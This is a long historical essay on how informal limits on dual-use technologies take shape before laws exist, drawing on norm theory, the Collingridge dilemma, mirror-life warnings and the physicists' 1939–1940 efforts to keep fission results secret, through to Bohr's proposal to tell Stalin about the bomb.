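# How limits on a new dual-use technology form before any rules exist

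## What is a dual-use technology, and what is a norm?

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose proteins, DNA and other key molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. In December 2024, when no law or treaty dealt with such organisms, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for a broad discussion of what to do about them. The technical report behind the article called on scientists to pause research towards mirror life and on funders to commit to not supporting it, according to a summary by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

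Some of the people behind these requests build synthetic cells for a living. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, many researchers who had taken part in a National Science Foundation meeting five years earlier had since changed their minds. They had come to fear that, in the worst case, the organisms would multiply without predators and evade the immune defences of people, plants and animals. Physicists working on nuclear fission in 1939 and molecular biologists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) in 1974 also had to choose what to study, publish, build or release before there were accepted rules for making that choice. AI companies face the same kind of decision with each more capable model.

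A dual-use technology is a technology or body of knowledge that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Official definitions are mostly narrower, and *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares several. The European Commission applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and US export regulations do much the same. These definitions are based on the technology itself, whereas a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology focused on the user and described a dilemma wherever the same techniques could be used for human betterment or bioterrorism. Analysts at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that could do harm by accident. The fear about mirror bacteria is that a laboratory leak alone might be enough to cause harm, so a definition that covers only military uses could leave them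 out.

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, whether or not a law requires it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual academic definition, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm carries a judgement of right and wrong, people who break one tend to explain themselves, and their explanations are evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the United States, which in the 1990s felt obliged by the norm against land mines to justify its continued use of them in South Korea.

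Announcing a rule does not create a norm. American complaints about commercial cyber espionage, for example, produced no norm until China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on (Finnemore 2017, *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*). Finnemore also separates norms from principles. "Information ought to be free" is a principle because it leaves open who must do what. The mirror-life appeal is specific enough to be a norm, since it assigns one duty to scientists and another to funders, but in December 2024 it was still a proposal.

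A norm entrepreneur is a person or organization that campaigns to get others to accept a new norm. The textbook example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention.

Self-regulation means limits that the developers of a technology set for themselves. For companies, *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) describes it as the voluntary adoption of guidelines, principles and oversight without a direct legal mandate. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research, publication or use. It is a form of self-regulation when developers agree on it among themselves, but governments can also agree on one.

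### Five points at which a limit can apply

A limit on a technology can apply at any of five points:

- Doing the research. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked others to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments, as Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, recount.
- Publishing it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new results on fission.
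- Building the device. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile them, in the summary of Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*.
- Using it. The Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and expanding bullets in war.
- Giving others access. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly over the circulation of fissile materials inside the country.

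The drawbacks depend on where the limit falls. Halting research prevents the benefits along with the harms, and removes the chance to learn how large either would have been. A ban on use allows peaceful applications but leaves the weapon in existence for anyone who later decides to break the ban. Trager traces bans on use to the twelfth century, when the Catholic Church tried to stop Christians from using projectile weapons against one another, whereas wide support for limiting the spread of a technology in peacetime dates only from 1945. He argues that it may be much easier to keep a capability from spreading than to destroy it once it has spread.

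People who agree about a danger can still disagree about where to put the limit. Szilard wanted fission research to continue out of public view, while Berg's group wanted some experiments not to be done at all. Whole fields also differ. In the preface to Harris's volume, Robert Rosner observes that governments broadly agree on restricting access to the technology behind nuclear weapons, while many biologists oppose any limits on access to research findings or their circulation, even those that could lead to great harm.

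### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to adopt a standard that most do not yet hold. They name the problem and dramatise it, and they need an organisation to work from, either one they founded or an existing body such as the United Nations. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain what motivates many of these people without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in the cause.

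The second stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, rarely fewer than about a third of all states. Some states' support matters more than others': a ban on land mines needs countries that make them. After that point, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, to fit in, or to be well thought of. The campaign for women's suffrage won over twenty states between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty that December.

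In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful, for example. Habit and professional training both help people internalise norms, since training teaches doctors, soldiers or lawyers what to value as well as what to know.

Finnemore and Sikkink built the model by generalising from cases. They acknowledge that many norms never reach the threshold and that nobody had a theory of why some do. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) still treats the life cycle as a mandatory point of reference but finds its last stage problematic. A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, *death to norms* (2012), similarly objects that a cycle ending at internalisation leaves out how norms collapse. Because the theory was not particularly concerned with weapons based on emerging technology,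 Mazanec had to extend it to cover them in *Norm Wars* (2014).

For dual-use technology, the larger gap is in the first stage. Dunant was a banker asking generals to change their conduct, whereas Berg and Szilard wanted limits on the kind of work they did themselves. *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, by Hurel and Lobato, draws on earlier research about companies to describe how this stage changes when the developer is the norm entrepreneur. Campaign groups lobby and shame other people, while a company usually begins by changing its own behaviour and then offers the result to its peers as a best practice. Its motives may be ethical, but they may also include heading off state regulation. Outsiders who accept its technical expertise may still doubt its right to help write the rules.

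Their main case is Microsoft, whose chief legal officer, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017 to protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. Microsoft was unusual in proposing norms for governments as well as for its peers, and this drew suspicion. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that, after an earlier Microsoft paper on cyber norms, some officials asked why the company had proposed norms only for states.

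A norm of secrecy among developers may also need near-unanimous support on the first day, when it has the least authority. If nine of ten laboratories withhold a finding and the tenth publishes it, the finding is public. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty, because each additional state that gave up mines did some good by itself. Professions in the dual-use cases also often have to invent the standard. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, professions mostly pass on a settled standard at the end of the cycle, although experts sometimes help a norm along early, as staff of international organisations.

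### The Collingridge dilemma

Developers who want to set a limit early face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, society could control it, but people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

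The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects show only when people use it on a large scale. By then, firms and institutions have organized themselves around it and have an interest in keeping it. A technology can also become hard to restrict as it spreads, even without lobbying. Rosner notes that high-precision computer-controlled machining, once rare enough to restrict, is now within the budget of a well-funded terrorist group.

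Four decades of experience show that dangerous technologies can sometimes be controlled despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies several conditions that make this easier. A new machine may do harm through pollutants that regulators already understand. Or the danger may be confined to a few facilities with competent operators, where engineers can build in successive layers of safety. Collingridge thought civilian nuclear power was the clearest instance of his dilemma, but the article calls its safety record a remarkable success. Projected radiation deaths are zero for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, though about 4,000 for Chernobyl. Risks that arise in research itself, before anyone has a product to defend, have also been easier to manage.

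Control has been harder where the cause of harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people react to an innovation, and where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Mirror bacteria are easier to control in one respect, because the risk arises in research, but harder in another, because the harm would come through a biological mechanism that nobody has ever observed at work. Advanced AI has most of the features that make control difficult. The article also acknowledges that in its successful cases regulation often lagged behind and then caught up, which works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

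Collingridge advised people to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose errors they could later correct, a quality he called corrigibility, rather than to try harder to predict a technology's effects. Genus and Stirling also take from his work the point that experience of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even when nobody yet understands the new technology in detail.

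People facing a new technology draw on similar decisions from the past, so they are never entirely without precedent. Finnemore and Sikkink write that new norms "never enter a normative vacuum". Some precedents come from older law. Officials of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, adopted existing military secrecy procedures, some of which went back to the Espionage Act of 1917. Other precedents come from professional custom. When Szilard's first appeal failed, he proposed that physicists submit their papers as usual, so that the journals would record who had priority, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones. People also draw on precedents by analogy, and the old prohibition on poison helped to sustain the one on chemical weapons.

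Rules borrowed from an older setting still reflect the purposes they were written for. Finnemore cites the decision to regulate internet surveillance tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control body with roots in the Cold War. Many critics argued that the resulting norms favoured security concerns over the needs of the researchers who respond to cyberattacks. The secrecy rules of the Manhattan Project outlived the war, and Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the system that grew out of them cut off legitimate research and stifled political debate. They advise comparing a new technology with several old ones and examining where each comparison fails as closely as where it fits.

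### Developers, funders and advisers

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. In the history of dual-use technology, three groups have had that power, and each has a different way of using it.

Developers are the scientists, engineers and companies who work on the technology. They are often the first to see a danger, and they can decline to run an experiment, keep a result to themselves or refuse to release a product. They can do this immediately and without anyone's permission, but their restraint does not stop a rival who disagrees.

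Funders can attach conditions to their money. The American safety guidelines of 1976 for recombinant DNA governed only researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health. The guidelines drew on proposals from a conference of biologists at Asilomar in California. States are the largest funders, and they can also legislate, classify information and prosecute. They are also the main buyers of weapons, so they have reasons to want a technology as well as reasons to restrain it.

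Outside advisers, such as independent scientists, ethicists, campaign groups and expert committees, have information, arguments and a hearing from officials or the press, but they don't control the laboratory or the budget. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that networks of such advisers can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it.

People move from one group to another. J. Robert Oppenheimer helped lead the wartime bomb programme and later chaired the committee that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. Institutions also overlap. A government agency, for example, may pay a private facility to carry out biodefence research. In the mirror-life case, people with the skills to work towards making the organisms joined immunologists and biosecurity specialists in writing the warning. They also helped found a nonprofit organisation to carry it further, and addressed half of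 their appeal to funders.

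## Why did physicists fail to keep fission secret in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the average number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, or fissions. A neutron that strikes the nucleus can cause fission. One fission releases a lot of energy for its size, but Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that getting a useful amount means scaling it up by more than 20 orders of magnitude. A chain reaction can do this, because neutrons from one fission cause others. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so the reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons per fission that cause another fission. One fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if it is exactly 1, and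 grows if it is above 1. With *k* equal to 2, about eighty generations would split a kilogram of uranium. Since *k* is always lower than the number of neutrons released, a measurement of one neutron per fission would have ruled out a chain reaction. Two would have left the matter in doubt, and three or more would have made a chain reaction look likely. The true figure, which nobody knew in January 1939, is about 2.5.

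### The secret patent and the 1935 proposal

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years before anyone knew of fission. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that the idea came to him in London in 1933, some time after he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed industrial atomic energy as moonshine. He had also read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In March 1934 he began filing British patent applications that set out the laws of such a reaction, including the idea of a critical mass. He assigned one of the resulting patents to the Admiralty without payment because British law let an inventor keep a patent secret only by giving it to the government. The Admiralty had it sealed in 1936, and it stayed unpublished until 1949.

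Szilard said he did this to keep the idea from becoming public. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilard instead wanted to show the idea to military and technical officials, hoping they would pay for research. The officials did not fund any. In December 1938, after experiments on the element indium had failed, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent as unworkable. Five weeks later, after hearing about fission, he telegraphed to cancel the letter.

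Szilard first proposed a secrecy agreement in 1935, in a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. The historian Spencer Weart describes the letter in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Under the proposal, physicists would share results in the "dangerous zone" only with colleagues doing nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

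The British physicists who turned Szilard down had decent reasons. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Beryllium, one of his candidates, looked promising only because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and scientific secrecy was alien to them. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him.

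### Two ways of being conservative

Szilard had already moved to the United States when he heard about fission in January 1939. He wanted to approach the people most likely to think of a chain reaction next, including Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York as a refugee from Italy's race laws. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should be kept secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

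Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down something that would probably not happen and to Szilard meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi was cautious as scientists ordinarily are, in not claiming more than the evidence supports, whereas Szilard was cautious more like an engineer who plans for the load that would bring down a bridge. They could find out by experiment whether the ten per cent was too high or too low, but not how much openness to give up for a ten per cent risk. Physicists could also correct a mistaken decision to withhold a paper by publishing it later, but they could not take back a published one.

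The other man was Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that perhaps physicists should keep the subject out of print. But he did not quite ask Joliot to do so. He wrote that no one in New York had reached a decision and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help finding a job for another Italian refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group could reasonably conclude that Szilard was acting alone and that Fermi would publish as soon as he had results. When weeks passed without a cable, they took the idea to be dead. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's two close collaborators, recalled that they "simply published."

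Their paper, published in *Nature* in mid-March, showed that fission releases neutrons but not how many. By then physicists at Columbia had the same result. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi's team found them by another method. Together the two teams estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction seem only barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

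A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea intensely, but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to wait. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the number was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, since Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's. This assumed that the French needed to see Columbia's results more than they needed to publish their own, which would not be true of a group level with Columbia or slightly ahead. Szilard and Fermi left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

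### The telegram of 31 March

While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, drafted a telegram to Paris. Weisskopf signed it because he was a close friend of Hans Halban, Joliot's other collaborator. They reported that the Columbia authors had agreed to delay their papers and asked Joliot to do the same. Under the plan, physicists would keep sending papers to the journals, but the journals would not print them until it was certain no harm would follow. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

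The part about the journals had been added since 1935. The dated manuscripts would still show who had made a discovery first, so physicists would have to give up only the publicity.

The group recruited quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and everyone expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In the United States, Merle Tuve's laboratory at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois agreed to hold back future papers. John Tate, whose office at the *Physical Review* handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined. Niels Bohr, then visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and doubted even more that scientists could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along.

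Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had reported on 24 February that Richard Roberts, in Tuve's laboratory, had detected neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back the next day to point out that Roberts had seen delayed neutrons. The fragments of a split nucleus emit these some seconds afterwards, and they are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot replied the same day that he thought it best to publish now.

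### Why the French refused

Weart pieced together the French team's reasons for publishing from later testimony and interviews. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues also risked losing credit if they held back and another group published first, and without it they might not get the money to develop industrial nuclear power, which interested them most. They thought a power reactor was much nearer than a bomb, and they were right about the kind of bomb people then imagined, a mass of tons of natural uranium. Ord remarks that Joliot and Fermi both had a conflict of interest, since each was judging whether to suppress his own hard-won discovery.

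The French could also hardly believe that everyone would keep to the pact, as physicists had never made one like it. As far as they knew, its sponsors were two Central European refugees on the margins of the Columbia physics community. Weart thinks they might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Even if every laboratory complied, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why fission mattered.

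Finally, the French believed the news was already out. Besides the February report, they had very likely seen a Science Service release of 16 March that presented their *Nature* paper as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. The Carnegie group had found something else, but it looked to the French as though an American laboratory had published first. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, mentions only a version of this reason, blaming the refusal on a single letter to the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined.

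The mistake probably did not change the outcome, because Szilard corrected it within a day and Joliot's answer stayed the same. The French also doubted that others would keep silent, and that doubt was harder to remove. Eugene Wigner, another of the Hungarians, shared it, and had warned a British colleague that the Americans too would suffer if they kept silent and others did not. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, a weakness that later writers call the unilateralist's curse.

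In New York, Pegram decided to publish, partly because of a second misunderstanding. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and wrongly concluded that the secret had leaked. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a promise of secrecy. According to Weart, Pegram also did not know how many laboratories had already agreed to take part. The Columbia papers came out on 15 April.

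### What followed the paper of 22 April

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was about one neutron too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

German scientists reacted to the paper within days (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office to suggest an explosive. The physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which had called a conference by 29 April. The conference decided to obtain all the uranium stocks in Germany. When war broke out, Germany was the only great power with a military office devoted entirely to fission. In Britain, George Thomson warned the government, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to get as much Belgian uranium as they could.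 Badash and colleagues report that Soviet physicists also responded to the paper, but Weart says only that it may have played a part there.

The dates are so close together that it is hard to doubt the paper set off the German and British programmes. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". But success would have hidden only the neutron count. American newspapers and magazines had been writing about uranium explosives since February. In June Siegfried Flügge, in Berlin, published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Any well-equipped laboratory interested in chain reactions could have counted the neutrons itself. Few such laboratories existed in early 1939, so an embargo might have kept the count secret for some months, though it is hard to see how it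 could have done so for years. With war five months away, a few months could have mattered.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, went through the same debate on his own that June. He had written a paper on critical mass but hesitated to publish it because he didn't want to draw attention to the subject. He published once he had convinced himself that ordinary uranium was unlikely to sustain a chain reaction and that nobody would manage to separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235, which does most of the fissioning. Less than a year later, he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Instead of publishing, they wrote a secret memorandum to the British government.

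### Holding back papers one at a time

After September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and American physicists went on publishing much as before. A government committee on uranium, set up after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, had little interest in restricting publication. Szilard suggested to its chairman, Lyman Briggs, that young physicists who gave up publishing should be paid more, since they had not yet made their names, but nothing came of it. On 27 April 1940, an admiral sitting in on one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

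Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with detailed calculations for a reactor, concluding that there was a strong chance of making one work, and asked the editor to delay printing it until further notice. He also used the paper as leverage, telling Einstein that he would let it appear unless the government acted on uranium. Einstein passed this on to the White House through an intermediary. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

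The next dispute over secrecy concerned carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb hardly any neutrons itself. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. When Szilard suggested not publishing the value, Fermi "really lost his temper". This time Pegram, who had decided for publication a year earlier, sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the value secret.

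At the end of May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. He had worked out that uranium-238, the common isotope, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and predicted that this element, now called plutonium, would undergo fission. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied, with some exaggeration, that an official effort to withhold such papers was under way. Turner agreed to delay publication.

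Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and so demonstrated the first step of Turner's route. They published because they had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem, not out of defiance. Szilard could only persuade people who knew their work was sensitive, and McMillan and Abelson would never have thought of writing to him. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

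### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had heard a great deal about secrecy from Szilard and Wigner. He had a place in the National Research Council as a new member of its parent body, the National Academy of Sciences, and he proposed there a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June. The Council set up a committee covering every field of possible military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium led by Breit. The subcommittee's members included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey.

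Breit wrote to the journal editors on his own initiative. An editor who doubted whether a fission paper should appear would send a copy to Breit, who usually mailed it to the subcommittee and then told the editor their decision. They let harmless papers through, while sensitive ones went only to a few people working on the problem. Breit said he expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The arrangement had no legal force. Within a few weeks, by Weart's account, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, and the system was still nominally running in June 1945.

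The war was a major reason secrecy succeeded in 1940. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but now felt that the country was "in many respects essentially on a war basis". At the time, German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. The war had also made the task smaller. In 1939 Szilard needed physicists in four countries to agree. By June 1940 the British and the French had gone silent for their own reasons, so Breit needed agreement only from the Americans.

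Breit was also more persuasive because he wrote as the chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee. The French had received a telegram from Weisskopf and Szilard's promise, eight weeks earlier, to send a cable. Breit's position gave each editor some reason to think the other editors would comply too, although it did not make his arguments any better than Szilard's.

The two remaining differences, in the role of editors and the protection of credit, are smaller than they look. The plan of March 1939 already relied on editors and protected priority, and Tate had agreed to help. But it required authors to recognise a dangerous result and ask for a delay. Under Breit's plan, the editor could send a paper for review whether or not its authors had noticed a danger, a check that the neptunium letter had lacked. Breit's plan also protected credit more firmly, because a standing committee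 held the manuscripts and had promised to see them published.

### How much did the secrecy achieve?

Weart thinks publishing the carbon value might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the Heidelberg physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. On this view, Fermi's figure would have given them reason to try carbon again.

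In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth re-examined the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area. Bothe got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, just under the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Fermi had got 3.0, and the modern figure is 3.15. Bothe's figure was wrong for carbon but roughly right for German graphite, which contained about seven parts per million of boron, an element that absorbs neutrons strongly. With modern constants, that graphite's absorption comes out at 7.7.

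Park and colleagues also show that the Germans found out about the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, detected it within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had contained boron, but it dropped graphite anyway because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The Americans had access to an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Fermi's own value was partly luck. The graphite he probably used should have given about 5.2, and Park and colleagues attribute his lower reading to experimental errors.

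This makes the carbon secret look less valuable than Weart supposed. Publishing the figure for carbon in mid-1940 might still have led the Germans to look for purer graphite before wartime shortages set in, and Ord still treats the misjudgement of graphite as a surprisingly important obstacle. But he also notes that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that could have used the information seem not to have noticed. According to Ord, the Germans had Turner's idea themselves by July 1940, so withholding Turner's paper can have delayed them only slightly. The Soviets learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies.

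The missing papers also gave the Soviets a clue. According to Ord, who relies on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, the Soviets realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. In a better-known version, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked for American papers on fission in early 1942, found none, and wrote to Stalin. The date matters because the gap had different causes in each year. In 1940, it would have been mostly the work of Breit's committee. By 1942, so many physicists had gone into war work that, as Smyth notes, hardly any papers reached the committee, and a rival could have noticed their absence even without censorship.

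American physicists had drawn the same kind of inference about Germany, where papers on fission seemed to dry up in late 1939. After the war, the Soviets drew another from Smyth's own book. The first printing included a sentence on reactor poisoning, a technical problem that officials had meant to keep secret, so they removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided revealing its interest in a bomb in 1940. That information was valuable because governments hesitated to pay for a bomb largely because they did not know whether anyone could build one in time.

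Katja Grace examined Szilard's overall effect in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, she found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor won military attention. His other secrecy efforts were more successful. He got many sensitive results withheld and seems to have encouraged others to do the same. She estimates that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", though this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI adds that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

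In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein called the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, above the patent and the letter to Roosevelt, because it got physicists thinking concretely about security and left behind a working system for reviewing papers. The physicists who built that system expected it to be temporary, but civilian officials took it over during the war, and by 1943 the army controlled it.

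## Who decided how the atomic bomb would be used and controlled?

On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, told President Roosevelt what British scientists had concluded about a uranium bomb. He added that scientists in Britain also advised on how to use it. According to Ord, Roosevelt did not want scientists to do this in the United States and reserved policy for a small group. OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, lists the group's members as Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush then told the physicists to help make the bomb and not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. His diaries show that he especially wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

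In 1939 Szilard could do an important experiment with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. By Ord's figures the government spent about $15 million on its first three years of fission work and $1.8 billion on the next three. Once the state owned the project, physicists could no longer withhold it, and anyone who objected could only resign or try to persuade an official. Ord thinks shutting the physicists out of the decisions was a large mistake, since the politicians spent so little time on the subject that much of the best thinking about it came from the laboratories.

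### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He quickly concluded that the alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war and that an arms race would follow. Oppenheimer explained Bohr's reasoning in a 1964 lecture, reproduced in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023). Bohr thought atomic energy could be controlled only in an "open world", in which states disclosed anything that might threaten the others. He expected Soviet leaders to find this very hard to accept, so he thought the Western Allies had to approach them early, while the bomb was unfinished and the two sides were still allies.

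In a memorandum of March 1945, Niels Bohr suggested that governments start by asking what each would do if the physics they all knew in outline led to a weapon. He did not propose handing over designs. He warned that if governments waited until preparations for an arms race were well advanced, the same approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

Bohr took this case to statesmen because he did not believe in committees. He won over Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice whom Roosevelt listened to. Frankfurter spoke to the president early in 1944 and found him interested. Churchill was much less receptive. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (the F. A. Lindemann to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935), did nothing to prepare him for his meeting with Bohr. Bohr could hardly talk at that meeting. Roosevelt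 met Bohr at the end of August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

Three weeks later, at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled a one-page note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it they rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bohr had wanted a private conversation with Stalin and had never suggested informing the world.

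Other officials had misunderstood Bohr even more. Bush met Roosevelt and Cherwell on 22 September, and in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) he wrote that Bohr proposed immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by British and American control of the bomb. The last was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush and Cherwell vouched for his value to the project, and the suspicion of him passed, but he never regained access to the president.

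Churchill's hostility and Roosevelt's worry about leaks would probably have stopped Bohr however clearly he spoke. Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose by telling Stalin about the bomb, since his spies had already told him, but that doing so might not have prevented the Cold War. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope on that score".

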